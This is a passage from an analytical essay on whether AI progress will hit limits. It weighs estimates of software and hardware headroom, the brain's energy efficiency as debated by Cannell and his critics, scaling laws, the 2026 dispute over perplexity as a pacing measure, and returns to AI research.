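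The estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain comes from Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They list several ways to improve on human learning. For example, people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and much of what they take in does little for any particular skill. Davidson and Houlden asked people with relevant expertise to guess how much each improvement might help, and multiplied the answers. They put the gain from better data at 3-fold to 300-fold and the gain from a fundamentally better learning algorithm at 3-fold to 30-fold.

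A reader asked why the second range stopped at 30 rather than 300 or three million, since known physical limits such as Landauer's barely constrain it. Davidson agreed that this part was "especially ungrounded" and that a much wider range would be fair. He said the guesses were still somewhat informative, because the exercise could have found no large improvements but found several. Another reader added up the paper's upper guesses and got 14 orders of magnitude. The paper had given the sum as 12 and then lowered it to 10, partly to avoid counting the same gain twice. Davidson accepted the correction. With 14 in place of 10, Forethought's range for software would run from 9 to 19.

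Past progress gives some reason to prefer the lower figures. In machine learning, the largest well-supported gains in efficiency at a fixed level of performance are about two orders of magnitude. One such gain took three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. But these gains measure how far new methods reduce the resources needed to reproduce an old result. There may be more room to get better results from the same resources, and hardly anyone has measured gains of that kind. Much larger gains have also occurred elsewhere in computing. One of Davidson and Houlden's readers estimated that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

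*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that software gains will run out. It argues that early machine learning researchers left many easy improvements for others to find because they were seldom professional software engineers concerned with efficiency. This is a plausible reason for progress to slow eventually, but it doesn't show how much room remains. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates that software is improving about fourfold a year, with substantial uncertainty. At that rate, 12 orders of magnitude of improvement would take about 20 years.

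In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), progress eventually levels off at "the limits of intelligence", but this ceiling usually has little effect on the forecasts of how soon AI will far surpass people. How quickly improvements become harder to find matters much more. If AI systems already do all AI research, and speed it up only by getting better at choosing and interpreting experiments, then in the model's median case each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. The tenth doubling therefore takes about five times as long as the first. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster instead.

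*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), an earlier forecast from the same group, estimates how long human researchers with a fixed supply of chips would need to get from an AI far better than they are at AI research to one far better than people at everything. The median is 95 years, and the 80% range runs from 2.4 years to a million. Forethought estimates how much improvement is possible, while the AI Futures Project estimates how much research each improvement takes, so progress could be very slow even if there is a lot of room for improvement.

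Other estimates of the ceiling for software are no better supported. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* includes one whose default range comes from a poll within the organisation. Twelve orders of magnitude is a reasonable guess, but someone who accepted Forethought's method could defend anything from about 7 to 19. These estimates don't support the claim that software has little room left to improve, but they are too uncertain to rule it out.

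### The slowdown in chips

The best evidence for the limits argument is the recent history of computer hardware. Vinding cites slower progress in transistor size, clock speed, hard-disk storage costs, energy efficiency and the performance of the fastest supercomputers.

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors per chip at which each transistor cost the least. Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, dates the end of this version to 2011. Chip makers have kept fitting more transistors on a chip since then, but the cost per transistor has risen to a level last seen around 2005.

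Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, has been flat since 2004. The heat from a chip rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. For decades, smaller transistors could work at lower voltages, which allowed a faster clock without more heat. That stopped when lower voltages made transistors leak too much current while switched off.

Energy efficiency has continued to improve, but more slowly. Ho and colleagues report that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. The first rate gives a 100-fold gain in a decade and the second a 13-fold gain.

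The chip industry forecasts only modest reductions in transistor size. Chip makers call their recent processes "3 nanometre", but the gates of neighbouring transistors are about 48 nanometres apart. A 2022 industry roadmap expected this distance to fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank equally in both directions, 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area. If the number had doubled every two years, it would have grown about 180-fold over the same 15 years. Chip makers can also stack transistors in layers. Constantin expected such designs to raise density at least tenfold by 2030, though stacking makes heat harder to remove.

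The slowdown in supercomputers is harder to interpret. Vinding found that by 2022 the fastest machine was about ten times slower than the 1993–2013 trend predicted. But the standard ranking measures speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI seldom needs, and covers only machines whose owners submit results. Many of the largest AI clusters do not appear in it.

Vinding infers that slower progress in hardware will also slow progress in software, since the two have advanced together and researchers need computing power to develop better methods. This is reasonable if growth in the total supply of computing power slows. But that supply depends on how many chips companies buy as well as on how good each chip is.

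Constantin's 2023 forecast shows how hard it is to predict when a real hardware problem will limit AI progress. In 20 years, processors had become 90,000 times faster at calculation but only 30 times faster at fetching data from memory. Constantin calculated that if this gap limited training, the computing power used by the largest models could grow no more than threefold by 2030. She added that better memory and software might loosen the constraint, and mentioned FlashAttention, a method that makes a model read from memory less often. Engineers found ways to work around the bottleneck, as they had with optical lithography, and training runs soon exceeded the threefold limit.

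### Where the growth in AI computing power has come from

Individual AI chips have improved since 2022, partly by becoming larger. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, performs 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations a second as the H100 of 2022. It has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, compared with 80 billion on one, and draws 1,000 watts instead of 700. Its energy efficiency is therefore only about 1.6 times as high, which lowers the headroom factor for present technology from about 207 to about 130. Newer chips also gain speed by working with shorter numbers. Halving the bits per number roughly doubles the speed, but designers have already gone from 16 bits to 8 to 4, and can't halve them many more times.

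The computing power used in training has grown much faster than chips have improved. Constantin cites an estimate that it rose by about eight orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 5.3-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) find that it grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, even though hardware improvement slowed.

Constantin's formula for the size of a training run helps to explain why:

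training time × number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use.

The speed of AI chips has doubled about every two years, which is about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year. Dividing the 5.3-fold annual growth in training compute by both factors leaves about 2.7-fold a year, which must have come mainly from using more chips. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about a fifth of the growth, longer runs for another fifth and more chips for the remaining three fifths. The split is approximate because the estimates cover different periods.

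OpenAI's use of electricity fits this pattern. The company has reported that its computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, roughly threefold a year. Energy efficiency improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the growth came from building and powering more machines.

Better chips probably account for a larger share of the growth in the world's total stock of AI computing power than of the growth in the largest training runs, because the stock grows more slowly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the stock would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s. If chips keep improving at the usual rate, faster chips would multiply the stock by about 1.4 each year, and having more chips would multiply it by about 1.6.

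Growth that depends on spending is also limited. If a company spent $10 billion on chips in one year and increased the amount 2.7-fold every year, it would be spending $100 trillion a year after a little over nine years, close to the output of the whole world economy. Lengthening training runs will also stop helping before long. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to last a full year by about 2029, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036, and thinks companies are unlikely to run them for longer. If runs stopped getting longer, growth of 5.3-fold a year would fall to about 3.8-fold.

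The growth of AI computing power will therefore almost certainly slow within about a decade, well before present chip technology reaches its estimated limit. A shortage of money, energy or time would cause the slowdown, and better software could make up for some of it.

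## Is the human brain already close to the limit?

Forethought used the brain as a yardstick for AI training and assumed that machines could go far beyond it, but other writers think the brain is already close to the limit. Animals have had nervous systems for more than 500 million years, so evolution has had a long time to refine the brain, which makes it the closest natural parallel to a mature technology. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), the brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), this high energy use is the reason for presuming that evolution has made the brain highly energy-efficient. If so, a machine that matched the brain might have little room left to improve.

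### Cannell's case

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument in most detail. Cannell was disputing a claim by Yudkowsky that the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. If Yudkowsky were right, hardware could still improve a millionfold after AI matched the brain. Cannell thinks the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. He bases this on the cost of a reliable bit, the cost of moving it and the work a synapse does. (A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another.)

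At room temperature, the Landauer limit is about 0.018 electronvolts per erased bit (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules). Like Ho and colleagues, Cannell considers this too little for a reliable bit, and he puts the error rate at about half. If a bit has energy E, the chance of an error is roughly

e<sup>−E/kT</sup>,

with k and T as in the Landauer formula. The chance is about 2% at 0.1 electronvolts and less than one in a million billion at 1 electronvolt. On this reasoning, a highly reliable bit costs about 50 times the Landauer limit.

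Cannell then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that a signal must use the energy needed for one bit again at every tile. This gives roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre of wire. Wires in real chips fall in the same range, which Cannell takes as confirmation. The brain contains about a million kilometres of wiring, so if each stretch carries 10 bits a second, reliable signalling takes about 1 watt.

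The brain also has about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, each of which passes on a signal about once every two seconds. Cannell assumes that a synapse multiplies the incoming signal by a stored number, as artificial neural networks do, and that the more precise synapses work to about 8 bits, or 256 levels. A synapse represents these levels by the number of charged particles that cross it. A count of N particles varies randomly by about √N, so distinguishing 256 levels takes about 256², or 65,536, particles. Cannell uses about 100,000 and estimates that all the brain's synapses together use 0.1 to 1 watt.

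Wires and synapses together therefore need up to about 2 of the 10 watts that Cannell allows for the whole brain. He also attributes the brain's slowness to limited power. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, roughly a million times slower than a chip's clock, but a brain that ran a million times faster would need about 10 megawatts.

The brain also saves energy by storing its memories in the synapses that do the calculating. Cannell estimates that moving all the connection strengths of a brain-sized network 3 centimetres from memory to processor would take about 3,000 joules. Doing this a hundred times a second would require 300 kilowatts.

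### Does a reliable signal have to cost so much?

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a reliable signal must use far more than the Landauer energy for each nanometre it travels. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil argues that it need not. Protecting a bit from thermal noise takes a lot of energy, but a device could recover most of it when erasing the bit, so only the Landauer minimum has to become heat.

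Both sides cite Mike Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, who later joined the discussion under *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*. Frank explained that conventional circuits throw away all of the signal's energy. More complicated methods can in theory come closer to the minimum, but they take longer, and the equipment that controls them may use a lot of energy. Boyd, Riechers and Crutchfield (2020) add in *Refining Landauer's Stack* that if the steps that erase a bit look the same forwards and backwards in time, the energy required grows without limit as the chance of error approaches zero. They recommend developing methods whose steps look different in reverse.

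DaemonicSigil points out that moving a bit does not erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving it. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

The physicist Steven Byrnes applied the same reasoning to ordinary wires in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises gradually, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. The wire does not copy the bit from tile to tile, so the Landauer limit does not apply to each nanometre.

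Byrnes has another explanation for the high losses in chips. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire would stand out clearly from the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Because the loss grows with the square of the voltage, using 700 times the voltage a wire needs loses about 500,000 times as much energy. Engineers could avoid this with billions of tiny voltage converters, or with switches that work at about 1 millivolt. Byrnes believes that physics allows both but doubts that either will reach commercial chips soon.

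*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces a calculation by a participant called spxtr, who checked Cannell's figure against a real coaxial cable. If 1 watt of signal enters 100 metres of this cable, 0.906 watts turn into heat. Shannon's formula gives the cable a capacity of about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, roughly 200 times less than the lowest value in Cannell's range.

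Such a cable shows that Cannell's range is not a general law about wires, though it is much too thick for a chip or a skull and so doesn't show how to build a better brain. Cannell answered that the tiles should be longer in thicker wires. This change may bring the model closer to the measured loss, but it also makes the limit depend on the wire's design.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had given a talk supporting Cannell's claims and organised a prize for checking them. After the debate he called the tile model "likely invalid", though he described himself as a layman. Cannell replied to critics that he had always meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of their signals, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. His limit is therefore a limit of that design, and the strongest evidence for it is that nobody has yet built a practical computer that avoids it.

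DaemonicSigil also rejects Cannell's figure for the energy synapses need. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers with charged particles takes about 6,000 electronvolts by Cannell's method, but a digital circuit that erased only the 16 input bits could in principle use about 0.3. Real circuits also erase many intermediate results, but even erasing a thousand bits would require a minimum of only about 18 electronvolts. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) goes further and argues that the Landauer limit does not directly apply to continuous analogue calculation. In the networks it analyses, an infinitely slow calculation needs no energy, and the unavoidable energy use comes from memory.

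### Where the brain's energy goes

Measurements of the brain support one part of Cannell's account, that wiring uses a large share of the brain's energy. The brain receives roughly 20 watts as glucose. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses only 0.1 watts of this for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, 35 times as much.

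But Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times more energy than the physical ideal. Yudkowsky had raised a similar objection to Cannell, pointing out that each signal releases about 10,000 molecules across a synapse and sends thousands of ions through the cell's membrane, and that the cell then has to pump them back. Cannell replied that a synapse needs many particles because it multiplies with some precision and also stores and updates what it has learned. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

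Published estimates of how much more energy the brain uses than its limit vary enormously:

| Source | Energy used, as a multiple of the limit | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 1.26 | The brain performs about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> high-precision operations a second |
| *Brain Efficiency* | about 10 | Signals lose all their energy, as in conventional computers |
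| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | about 1 million | Each of the brain's operations counts as one erased bit |
| Levy and Calvert | about 100 million | Only the energy spent on computation in the cortex counts |

The lowest figure comes from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which estimates that the brain performs thousands of times more operations than Cannell estimates. The more operations a brain performs, the closer it must be to the limit, but nobody can observe how many operations thinking requires. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) assumes 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule, a hundredfold range.

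Comparing the brain and a chip at the same task avoids this problem, but the answer depends on the task. If a person takes two minutes to multiply two long numbers, the brain uses about 2,400 joules. With that much energy, Nvidia's H100 chip could do about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> multiplications of 16-bit numbers. Cannell accepts that brains are inefficient at arithmetic and limits his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision.

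### Energy efficiency and ability

A brain could be at its energy limit without being at the limit of its ability. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that the energy used per neuron varied by only 40%. Human neurons therefore do not use much less energy than mouse neurons. People can do far more than mice mainly because they have about 1,200 times as many neurons and connect them differently.

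Some constraints on human brains are biological. *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation* (Laughlin, 2013) describes neurons as devices of low energy density, which limits how much information they can carry and how precisely. A brain also has to fit through the birth canal, run on about 20 watts and learn within one lifetime. Cannell estimates that an older adult has taken in about 10 billion words. The language model GPT-3 was trained on about 100 billion. People learn more from each word, but a machine can make up for this by reading more.

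People find it even harder to share what they have learned. Speech carries roughly 40 bits of information a second, while a fast link in a data centre carries 400 billion. Such a link can transfer a copy of a one-terabyte trained model in 20 seconds, and the copy has all the same abilities. Sending the same number of bits at the speed of speech would take more than 6,000 years.

Suppose engineers built a machine as efficient as the brain and gave it a megawatt, the power of a small data centre. It could run 50,000 copies of a brain-sized system at 20 watts each. Working around the clock, they would put in the hours of about 220,000 full-time employees. Alternatively, the machine could run one copy 50,000 times faster and complete a year's thinking in about ten minutes. Cannell's figures imply that power rises in proportion to speed, so each thought would still take the same energy, but the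 machine would have to be much larger than a skull to get rid of the heat.

Less efficient machines could still run many copies. The table assumes that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour:

| Power per copy | Copies per megawatt | Electricity per copy per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 watts, like a brain | 50,000 | $18 |
| 1 kilowatt, Cannell's 2022 estimate for graphics chips | 1,000 | $880 |
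| 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times a brain | 50 | $17,500 |

The last row works out at $2 an hour. Byrnes noted in the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) that an AI with a human's abilities would cost less than the minimum wage to power even if it used a thousand times more energy than a brain. The chips would cost more than the electricity, and he expects a shortage of chips long before a shortage of power.

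These figures assume that developers know how to make a system as capable as a person, and 50,000 copies would not be 50,000 times as capable as one. Still, they show that a limit per joule does little to restrict the total. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 could have powered 95 million copies at the brain's efficiency, or 1.9 million at a kilowatt each.

Cannell thinks AI still has a lot of room to grow. He expects that better hardware and software could eventually support up to a trillion brain-scale AI systems and make the world economy at least 100 times larger. He was arguing against a sudden takeoff, in which one AI rewrites its own software and becomes vastly more capable within hours or days. His argument about energy applies to that scenario because such an AI would be limited to the hardware it already had. But the argument also depends on the claim that the brain's learning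 methods are hard to improve on, and he calls his evidence for that "softer and less quantitative".

*But won't we run out of data*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a hopeful lesson for AI developers from the same facts. It notes that a person runs on about 100 watts, the power of a large light bulb. General intelligence is therefore possible at that power, and today's machines are far from matching that efficiency.

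### Evolved and engineered devices

Evolution has brought some devices close to their limits. The enzyme ATP synthase, which makes the molecule that powers most of a cell's work, can convert energy with almost no loss. But age does not guarantee efficiency. Photosynthesis is more than two billion years old, yet the best silicon solar cells convert over four times as much of the energy in sunlight as crops could even in theory. Muscles turn roughly a quarter of their fuel's energy into motion, while electric motors convert a far larger share of the electricity they use. Plants and muscles are a harder design problem, though, because they also grow and repair themselves, which no solar panel or motor can do.

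Engineers have often surpassed very efficient evolved devices by using more energy or a larger machine. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit flew 13,560 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days without stopping to eat. An airliner can cover that distance in about 15 hours with hundreds of passengers, though it burns many tonnes of fuel. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* used the same comparison to argue that AI may matter most where it is free of the brain's constraints, just as aircraft don't have to run on a bird's food.

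Vision is an even closer parallel to Cannell's argument, because the eye's rod cells can respond to a single photon, the smallest amount of light. Yet the Hubble Space Telescope has photographed galaxies about ten billion times fainter than the naked eye can see, using a mirror 2.4 metres wide and collecting light from one small patch of sky for a total of about 23 days.

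## Does each further gain in computing buy less capability?

Chips and software may still have many orders of magnitude left to improve, but AI progress would slow if each one added less capability than the last or took far more research to achieve. An AI model's predictions do not improve in proportion to its size, whereas a telescope mirror twice as wide collects four times as much light. This version of the argument for limited room is the hardest to dismiss, because researchers have measured the diminishing returns it relies on.

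### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers train it to be a useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to score a model's predictions. Given the words "I really like", the model assigns a probability to the word that actually came next, "chocolate". The model's loss, also called its log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over every token in a text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the true next token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.30.

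A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as the model, its training text or its computing power grows. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A/N<sup>α</sup> is the error from the model being too small, and B/D<sup>β</sup> is the error from too little text. E, the irreducible loss, remains however large N and D become. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

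Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a model ten times larger that learns from ten times as much text needs a hundred times as much computing power. This step divides the error from model size by 10<sup>0.34</sup>, or 2.2, and the error from limited text by 10<sup>0.28</sup>, or 1.9. The table starts from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and repeats the step three times:

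| Computing power, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| 100 | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.062 | 1.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 1.72 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing halves the reducible loss, which is the part of the loss above E. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the last by only 0.03, although the last requires ten thousand times as much added computing.

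Fast growth in the inputs can hide diminishing returns. If training compute grows 5.3-fold a year and software improves fourfold, effective compute grows about 21-fold a year. The hundredfold increase needed to halve the reducible loss would then take about 18 months, and the loss would keep halving at that rate until money or energy for larger training runs became scarce.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the 2022 constants were wrong. They reconstructed the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper, and the published formula fitted that data poorly because DeepMind's fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values were 1.82 for E, 482 for A, 2,085 for B, 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β. With these, a hundredfold increase in computing power cuts the reducible loss by 56%, compared with 50% under the 2022 constants.

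The correction also raised the floor, which lowered Chinchilla's reducible loss from 0.25 to 0.16. The original formula had therefore overstated the remaining room by more than half, even though it was based on hundreds of experiments. Fitted floors have the same weakness as fitted S-curve ceilings. The original and corrected constants also describe the models and training text of 2022, so they are a poor guide to exact losses today.

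### What the floor means

Irreducible loss comes from unpredictability in the text. For example, no reader can know which name will follow "My sister is called". Even a predictor that gave every name exactly the right probability would have a positive loss. An irreducible loss of 1.82 is equivalent to guessing among about six equally likely tokens each time.

The floor does not directly limit ability, because predicting a text well can be much harder than writing it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a list in which each number is followed by its two prime factors. A person can write this list easily by choosing the primes first. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, and can predict the primes reliably only if it can factor large numbers. To reach the floor on such text, the model would need an ability that the writer may not have had.

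A model may also gain abilities that its loss on human text doesn't measure. Reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, rewards a language model for correct solutions whether or not a person would have written them.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter a great deal

Most tokens in a text are easy to predict, so the average loss mainly reflects routine words, grammar and punctuation. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and a better model raises the probability of the right step from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.0045 (the natural logarithm of 90, divided by 1,000), but the model can now complete an argument it almost always got wrong before.

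Long tasks magnify small improvements in the same way. If a task has 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99.8% of the time succeeds in 14% of attempts. Raising the figure to 99.9% gives a success rate of 37%, and 99.99% gives 90%. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so one mistake doesn't always ruin the task as it does in this example.

A lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. Suppose two models each answer two yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 45% both times, so it gets both wrong, and its average loss is 0.80. The other gives the right answers 95% and 15%, so it gets one right, but its average loss is 0.97. The second model's confidence in its wrong answer adds heavily to its loss but does not affect its count of correct answers.

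### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed the loss as a common measure of AI progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. A model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, because it needs to record only what it failed to predict. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

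OpenAI supported the proposal with its own measurements of loss on a fixed sample of its private code that the models had not trained on. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability (geometric mean) that the models gave the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

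In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's data therefore show that a very large change in ability accompanied a 0.15 fall in loss, but not how much ability would change with the next 0.15.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A fall from 0.76 to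 0.69 would take more than three years at the older rate and between five and six months at the newer one.

Under a scaling law, steady growth in computing power would instead reduce the loss by less each year. A sudden acceleration has to come from a jump in computing power, better training methods or a measurement error. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) favours a mixture of the first two. In gw's explanation, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. If so, the steep line is partly catch-up and may not last.

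Others question the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, pointed out that OpenAI tested its models on code, and that recent models train on more code than older ones. OpenAI also says its test sample was small, and different models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of openly available models on web pages, code and other text, and found that the choice of text made little difference to his results. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't remove it, since Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models.

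OpenAI plotted its losses against time, but Raschka would have liked to see them against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can tell whether each tenfold increase in computing power now lowers the loss by more or less than it used to.

The floor for OpenAI's code is also unknown, as Pachocki acknowledges. If the floor is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the reducible loss, which would require a 74-fold increase in effective compute by the 2022 formula. If the floor is 0.3, the same fall removed only a quarter of the reducible loss and required a sixfold increase. A floor of 0.6 would mean that OpenAI had made an enormous advance and had little further to go on this measure, while a floor of 0.3 would mean that it had made a modest advance and had a long way to go.

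### What loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not register what the model learns through reinforcement learning. The figures below, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, compare OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on a capability index:

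| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose by less, from 130 to 133 to 140.

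Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the unusually large GPT-4.5. The company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason step by step before they answer. Anyone who measured ability by loss would have concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had reached a plateau.

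Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens outside pretraining. He took 19 open models from January 2025 to July 2026 and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that progress (52%, with a 95% range of 35 to 75%) would have happened without lower pretraining loss. The share may differ for the leading closed models. Post-training may also run out of easy gains if the pretrained models beneath it stop improving.

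Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also show that perplexity can easily be a misleading measure of capability. A model that never writes the letter Z gives any text containing it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

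In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend at that point. Three METR researchers suggest, as a hypothesis, that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that OpenAI's models have relied on this skill and on raw prediction in changing proportions. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

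The scaling law therefore shows that each further gain in computing power reduces loss by less, but not that ability must improve by less, because the fall in loss does not determine the gain in ability. Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. In the charts that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024, each roughly equal gain in accuracy on a mathematics competition required several times as much computing power as the one before. However, even when scores on one test flatten, there is still room to improve on harder ones.

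### Returns to research

Better software can offset the growing amount of computing needed for each gain in capability, but only if researchers keep finding improvements. Economists describe how fast these become harder to find with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling all the research done so far would make software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

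The value of r matters most if AI systems take over the research. Suppose they do all of it on a fixed supply of chips, so that software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling cumulative effort again requires twice as much work as the previous doubling, while the number of researchers has grown by a factor of 2<sup>r</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes

2<sup>1 − r</sup>

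times as long as the one before:

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Length after ten further doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 8 times as long |
| 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | a quarter as long |

If the value is above 1, research speeds itself up because the additional researchers more than make up for the work getting harder. Research slows down if the value is below 1, even though AI systems do all of it.

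No technology with a limit can keep r constant. If software efficiency doubled a fixed number of times for every doubling of effort, it would eventually exceed any limit, so r must fall towards zero as the limit approaches. Research stops accelerating once r falls to 1, which may happen long before software reaches its limit. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero over the 12 orders of magnitude of improvement that Forethought estimates are possible for software. It would reach 1 after two orders of magnitude, when software was 100 times more efficient and a further ten-billionfold improvement was still possible.

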